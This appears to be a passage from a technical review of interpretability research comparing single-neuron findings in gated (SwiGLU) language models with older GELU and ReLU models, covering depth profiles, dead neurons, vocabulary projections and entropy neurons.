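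Using only a few neurons can damage the model's predictions, though. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* kept only the strongest neuron activations in every layer of Gemma 3 4B, which made the predictions much worse. Repairing them required training a linear correction to each layer's output. The corrected model then matched the original's predictions more closely than transcoders did, although it reproduced the layer outputs less accurately. The strongest neurons seem to carry most of the information needed for prediction, but the corrections add trained parts that the original model doesn't have.

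## Which findings from ReLU and GELU models hold in gated models?

Much of what researchers know about single neurons comes from models with ungated feed-forward layers, mainly GPT-2, which uses GELU, and OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta. Many of those findings depend on a neuron having only one input vector, or on its large activations being positive. A gated neuron has two input vectors, and its large activations can be negative, so researchers need to test each finding separately in gated models.

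### The order by depth

In a plain layer, the cosine between a neuron's input and output vectors shows whether the neuron adds to the direction it reads or subtracts from it. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) computed this cosine for GPT-2 and found that the neurons that subtract are mostly in the earlier layers. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024) found something similar in OPT, where some neurons in early layers detect a particular token and then suppress it. That paper used activations rather than weights, so these may not be the same kind of neuron.

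Gerstner and Schütze found the opposite order in all 12 of their gated models. The median linear–output cosine is positive in the early-middle layers, where neurons tend to write along the direction they read, and negative in the last few layers. Only the first layer differs much from model to model. They conclude that gated models have an internal structure "quite different from older models with GeLU or ReLU".

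The older order also appears outside GPT-2. Oh and colleagues trained GELU models with 4 to 12 layers from scratch and found that opposed neurons were again concentrated in the early layers. Almost no neurons near the start had a positive cosine, except in the first layer of the 12-layer models. In the second half of the layers, between 25% and 50% did.

Comparing the two kinds of model requires deciding which of a gated neuron's vectors corresponds to the plain neuron's input vector. Gerstner and Schütze's comparison uses the linear vector. Someone who treats the gate vector as the key would use the gate–output cosine instead, but its sign is arbitrary, because negating a neuron's linear and output vectors together flips it without changing what the neuron computes. They would then have no signed profile to compare with GPT-2's, and so would find no reversal.

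### Weights and behaviour

The cosine is also a poorer guide to behaviour in a gated neuron. For their GELU models, Oh and colleagues averaged the gradient of each neuron's activation over a sample of text and took the dot product of this average with the output vector. Its sign matched that of the input–output dot product for 96–99% of neurons. In a gated neuron the two signs can differ if the gate is usually closed, because a closed gate reverses the linear vector's part of the gradient.

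This is probably common, because Gerstner and Schütze found that in OLMo-7B the linear–output cosine is negatively correlated with how often the gate is open. Their published code computes the correlation within one layer, so the trend across layers does not explain it. The table shows what the correlation implies for a typical neuron at each end.

| Linear–output cosine | Where it is common | Usual state of the gate | Usual effect on the direction the linear vector reads |
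|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Early-middle layers | Closed | Weakens |
| Negative | Last layers | Open | Weakens |

So neurons with opposite cosines may usually have the same effect. Their average effects may still differ, because open gates can have much larger outputs than closed ones. For example, if a gate's output is 1.76 at one token in ten and −0.15 at the rest, it is negative at most tokens but its mean is slightly positive.

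Oh and colleagues' results for OLMo-1B, a SwiGLU model, support this interpretation. They examined the 16 neurons in each layer with the largest text-based measure in absolute value. In the first layers, the weights suggest amplification, but the text-based measure shows opposition. These neurons mostly oppose what they read, except in the last layer, where they amplify it. The strongest neurons in the GELU models also oppose what they read in most layers, with a few amplifying ones near the ends.

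The median linear–output cosine in the last layer of OLMo-1B is negative, which is puzzling. The two measures don't have to agree, because one covers 16 neurons and the other covers all neurons. The gradient also has a component along the gate vector, which the linear–output cosine leaves out.

The order by depth has therefore changed in the weights, and the evidence for that is strong. It may have changed much less in what the neurons do, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one gated model with about a billion parameters.

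A related finding seems to hold in gated models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, most neurons that are active very often have output vectors that point nearly opposite to their input vectors. Gerstner and Schütze's correlation is the gated counterpart, if "active" means that the gate is open. Nobody has a good explanation for either result.

There are only hypotheses so far about what the layers achieve with this arrangement. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that early-middle neurons add related information to a concept, for example by writing something about Dublin when they read "Ireland", and that late neurons remove whatever the next prediction doesn't need. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that closed gates make strengthening neurons shrink what they read, which fits poorly with the first half of this hypothesis.

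In 2025, Gerstner and Schütze planned ablation experiments to test it. *Weakening neurons* (2026), the follow-up by Gerstner and colleagues, sorts gated neurons into strengthening and weakening ones, and its subtitle describes the weakening ones as having "outsize influence". Supporting that claim requires interventions, because a neuron can have a strongly negative cosine and still have little effect on any prediction.

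### Dead neurons and token detectors

Voita and colleagues counted a neuron in OPT as dead if it never activated on a large, varied collection of text. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons were dead. The dead neurons were in the early part of the network, where many of the remaining neurons responded only to particular tokens or n-grams (short sequences of tokens).

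A dead ReLU neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. It also can't learn from those texts, because ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs, so no training signal reaches the neuron's weights. A SwiGLU neuron with a gate projection of −3 has a gate output of about −0.14 and a slope of about −0.09, so it still adds to the residual stream and can still learn. By the original definition, a SwiGLU model therefore has practically no dead neurons.

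A looser definition would count a neuron as dead if its gate never opens. This would be exact for ReGLU, but in SwiGLU it could include neurons whose negative gate values matter. Kong et al. found that removing such values from certain neurons does more damage as training proceeds, so a closed gate doesn't mean that training has switched a neuron off.

A better definition would call a neuron dead if, on a large sample of text, it never moves the residual stream by more than some small distance. This cutoff is arbitrary, but one could choose it by removing all the neurons below it together and checking that the model's predictions hardly change.

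No one seems to have published a count of dead neurons for a gated model, although most of the data needed for one exists. The dataset behind GLUScope contains the range of every neuron's activations in OLMo-7B, measured on a sample of 20 million tokens. Gerstner and Schütze chose that sample size to match the one Voita and colleagues used. Collecting the data took about five days on one GPU, but counting the dead neurons would require only a few more lines of code and the model's output vectors.

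Token detectors, as originally defined, also have not been tested in gated models. Voita and colleagues started with neurons and asked which tokens activated them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* instead started with common two-word phrases and looked for matching neurons in Gemma 3 4B. It found that almost no neurons had a given phrase in their strongest example. This does not show that gated neurons rarely specialise in n-grams, because a model could have many n-gram detectors and still have none for most of the phrases on a particular list.

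### Output vectors and the words they promote

In 2022, Geva and colleagues extended their key-value reading, arguing that feed-forward layers build predictions by promoting concepts in the vocabulary. In a ReLU model and in GPT-2, they multiplied each value by the model's final matrix and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. A ReLU neuron promotes these tokens whenever it is active, but a neuron in a gated model suppresses them when its activation is negative.

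Gurnee and colleagues' classification of GPT-2 neurons has the same limitation. They looked for neurons whose output vectors strongly affect a few tokens and hardly affect the others, so that the distribution of token scores has heavy tails (high kurtosis). They call a neuron a prediction neuron if the heavy tail is on the positive side and a suppression neuron if it is on the negative side.

Kurtosis is still meaningful in a gated model, but the side the tail is on is not, because reversing a neuron's linear and output vectors together moves the tail to the other side. This turns a prediction neuron into a suppression neuron even though it still computes the same function. Gerstner and Schütze found these neurons mostly in the last layers of OLMo-7B, a gated model, as in GPT-2.

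Two neurons from OLMo-7B show how much the sign can matter. Neuron 28.4737 behaves much as it would in a plain model. Its output vector matches "review", and its strongest activations are positive, for example on the line break after an e-book's description, where a review often follows.

Neuron 30.10972 matches "when", but it promotes that word through negative activations. One of the strongest is on "at" in a sentence about webpages, where "at once" would make sense. Gerstner and Schütze found what seems to be a version of the same text online with the words "at when". They suspect that paraphrasing software replaced "once" in the original with "when", a synonym that is wrong in this context, and that the model saw such a text in training. On other inputs, the neuron has positive activations and suppresses "when".

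For neurons like these two, we can restore most of the old reading by flipping the signs of both the linear and output vectors whenever the activation with the largest magnitude is negative. The highest-scoring tokens are then the ones the neuron promotes when it is most active. This works less well for neurons with large activations of both signs, such as the "again" neuron, 31.9634.

The vocabulary reading has limits in plain models too. Oh and colleagues measured how far every neuron in three GELU models with 405 million parameters moves the scores for the next token. They counted an effect as noticeable if it passed a quarter of the gap between the two highest scores. Only about one neuron in twelve had a noticeable effect, and five-sixths of those were in the last quarter of the layers.

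Most of the others worked through later layers. In seven cases out of ten, a neuron's contribution pointed against the direction it read, had little direct effect on the scores, and affected neurons in the next layers. These contributions faded to about three-fifths of the expected amount after four layers and about one-fifth after twelve. Most output vectors were a poor guide to the next word even without gating, which adds the problem of the sign.

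### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons in plain models affect the model's confidence, and this finding holds in gated models without adjustment. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied these entropy neurons, which have large output vectors but hardly favour any token over another. They act through the normalisation before the final matrix. An entropy neuron makes the residual stream longer, so the normalisation shrinks everything else in it, which brings the token scores closer together. The study found such neurons in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-2, which have plain GELU layers, and in Llama-2-7B and Gemma 2B, which have gated ones.

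The mechanism may carry over so well because it doesn't depend on the sign of the activation. If the residual stream r has no component along the output vector v, adding a·v to it gives

|r + a·v|² = |r|² + a²|v|²

The result is the same for a and −a, so the neuron lengthens the residual stream whether it adds or subtracts its output vector. If r has a component along v, the sign matters, but it matters less when that component is small.

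*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) tested whether entropy neurons also affect how models answer when the prompt contradicts what they learned in training. Removing these neurons made models more likely to answer from the prompt. The score for this shift was 2% in Pythia-1.4B, 2.5% in Phi-1.5, 3.3% in GPT-2 and 6.2% in Llama-3-8B, the only gated model of the four. The study also removed 100 random sets of other neurons, each the same size as the entropy set. Compared with these, the overall change in Phi-1.5's answers was in the top 1%, and results were similar in the other models. The models differ in many ways besides gating, so Llama's higher score doesn't show that gating strengthens the effect.

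### Patterns that trigger a neuron

The key-value reading began with a study by Geva and colleagues, in which annotators found at least one pattern in the texts that most activated each of 160 keys. No one appears to have repeated the study on a gated model. The closest work is by Ye and colleagues, who examined 50 neurons in Gemma-2-2B by hand and found no clear pattern for 36 of them.

The two studies had different standards, so their results don't show that gating has made neurons harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues' annotators only needed to find a pattern that occurred in at least three of 25 text prefixes, while Ye and colleagues' reader had to decide whether ten texts had something in common. By this stricter standard, the SAE features did hardly any better than the neurons, and many of the original ReLU keys might also have failed.

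A fair repeat of the original study would give the same annotators the same instructions for a gated model and a plain one. GLUScope's dataset lists the 16 most extreme activations for each sign combination, so the gated half could start from existing data. For 160 neurons, annotators would read up to 10,240 texts, compared with 4,000 in the original study. Collecting only the most positive and most negative activations would halve the number of texts, but it would miss cases like the "again" neuron, whose clearest examples have small activations. Annotators should also see some sets of randomly chosen texts without knowing it, because people tend to find patterns where there are none.

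Geva and colleagues also compared each value's top token with the token that followed the texts that activated its key. In upper layers, the two matched far more often than chance. In a gated model, this comparison would require checking the sign of the activation on each text. When the activation is negative, the relevant tokens are the value's lowest-scoring ones.

### What else changed with gating

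Gating is only one of the differences between GPT-2 and a model like Llama-3.1-8B. Llama also uses a simpler normalisation called RMSNorm, encodes positions by rotating vectors inside the attention layers, has no bias terms in its feed-forward layers, and was trained on far more text. Any of these differences could explain why a finding from GPT-2 does not hold in Llama.

Some of these alternatives already look unlikely as explanations for the reversal by depth. Oh and colleagues' GELU models use rotary position embeddings and were trained on recent web text, yet their weights follow the older order. Small GELU models trained on web pages, stories, news or books all developed much the same arrangement of opposed neurons. The arrangement disappeared only when the tokens were in random order, so it depends on some structure of language that all four kinds of text share.

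Model size is also a weak explanation for the reversal. Gerstner and Schütze's gated models include Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is smaller than the larger GPT-2 models. Oh and colleagues followed Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters through training and found that the strongest neurons outside the first and last layers became opposed early. Gating remains the most plausible cause, but normalisation, bias terms and the length of training could also contribute.

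To isolate the effect of gating, one would train two models that differ only in their feed-forward layers, with several random seeds for each. Oh and colleagues have done this on a small scale, training 12-layer GELU and SwiGLU models on the same kind of data, with the same settings and three seeds each. The GELU models have 123.6 million parameters and the SwiGLU models 123.5 million.

In every seed, for both SwiGLU and GELU models, the trained pairing of input and output vectors scored higher than all the shuffled pairings. Training therefore pairs what a neuron reads with what it writes, whether or not the layer is gated.

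The weight-only depth profiles in Oh and colleagues' main text come from GELU models. Comparing them with the same profile for the SwiGLU models is the most direct way to test whether gating causes the reversal.

Even this comparison can't isolate the effect of gating. A gated neuron has three vectors, so the SwiGLU models have only 2,046 neurons per layer, compared with 3,072 in the GELU models. A difference in the number of dead neurons, for example, might result from having fewer neurons rather than from gating. A third set of models, with SwiGLU and 3,072 neurons per layer, would distinguish the two explanations but would have more parameters.

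Larger pairs exist, but researchers have mostly compared their performance. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU at equal parameter counts, in a transformer variant that keeps its vectors at a fixed length. It finds that SwiGLU's advantage grows with scale, in models of up to 30 billion parameters, and reaches 1% of the training loss. Small differences in loss are little guide to how the neurons behave, since Ge and colleagues' SwiGLU and MemGLU models had almost the same loss but used their gates quite differently.

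They also tried three ways of suppressing the most open gates in trained SwiGLU models. For each, the increase in loss was two to four times as large at 30 million parameters as at 9 million. The architecture was the same, but the larger models had also trained on ten times as much text, so either model size or the amount of text could explain the difference. If an intervention's effect can vary this much within one architecture, a comparison between GPT-2 and Llama needs more than one model of each kind, in different sizes.

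GLUScope can't analyse mixture-of-experts models directly. In these models, a neuron receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. If a layer has 128 experts and each token goes to four of them, a neuron receives about 3% of tokens on average, or 625,000 out of 20 million. It could seem dead only because the router sent few tokens to its expert. Counts of active neurons in these models should therefore be based only on the tokens that reached each neuron.
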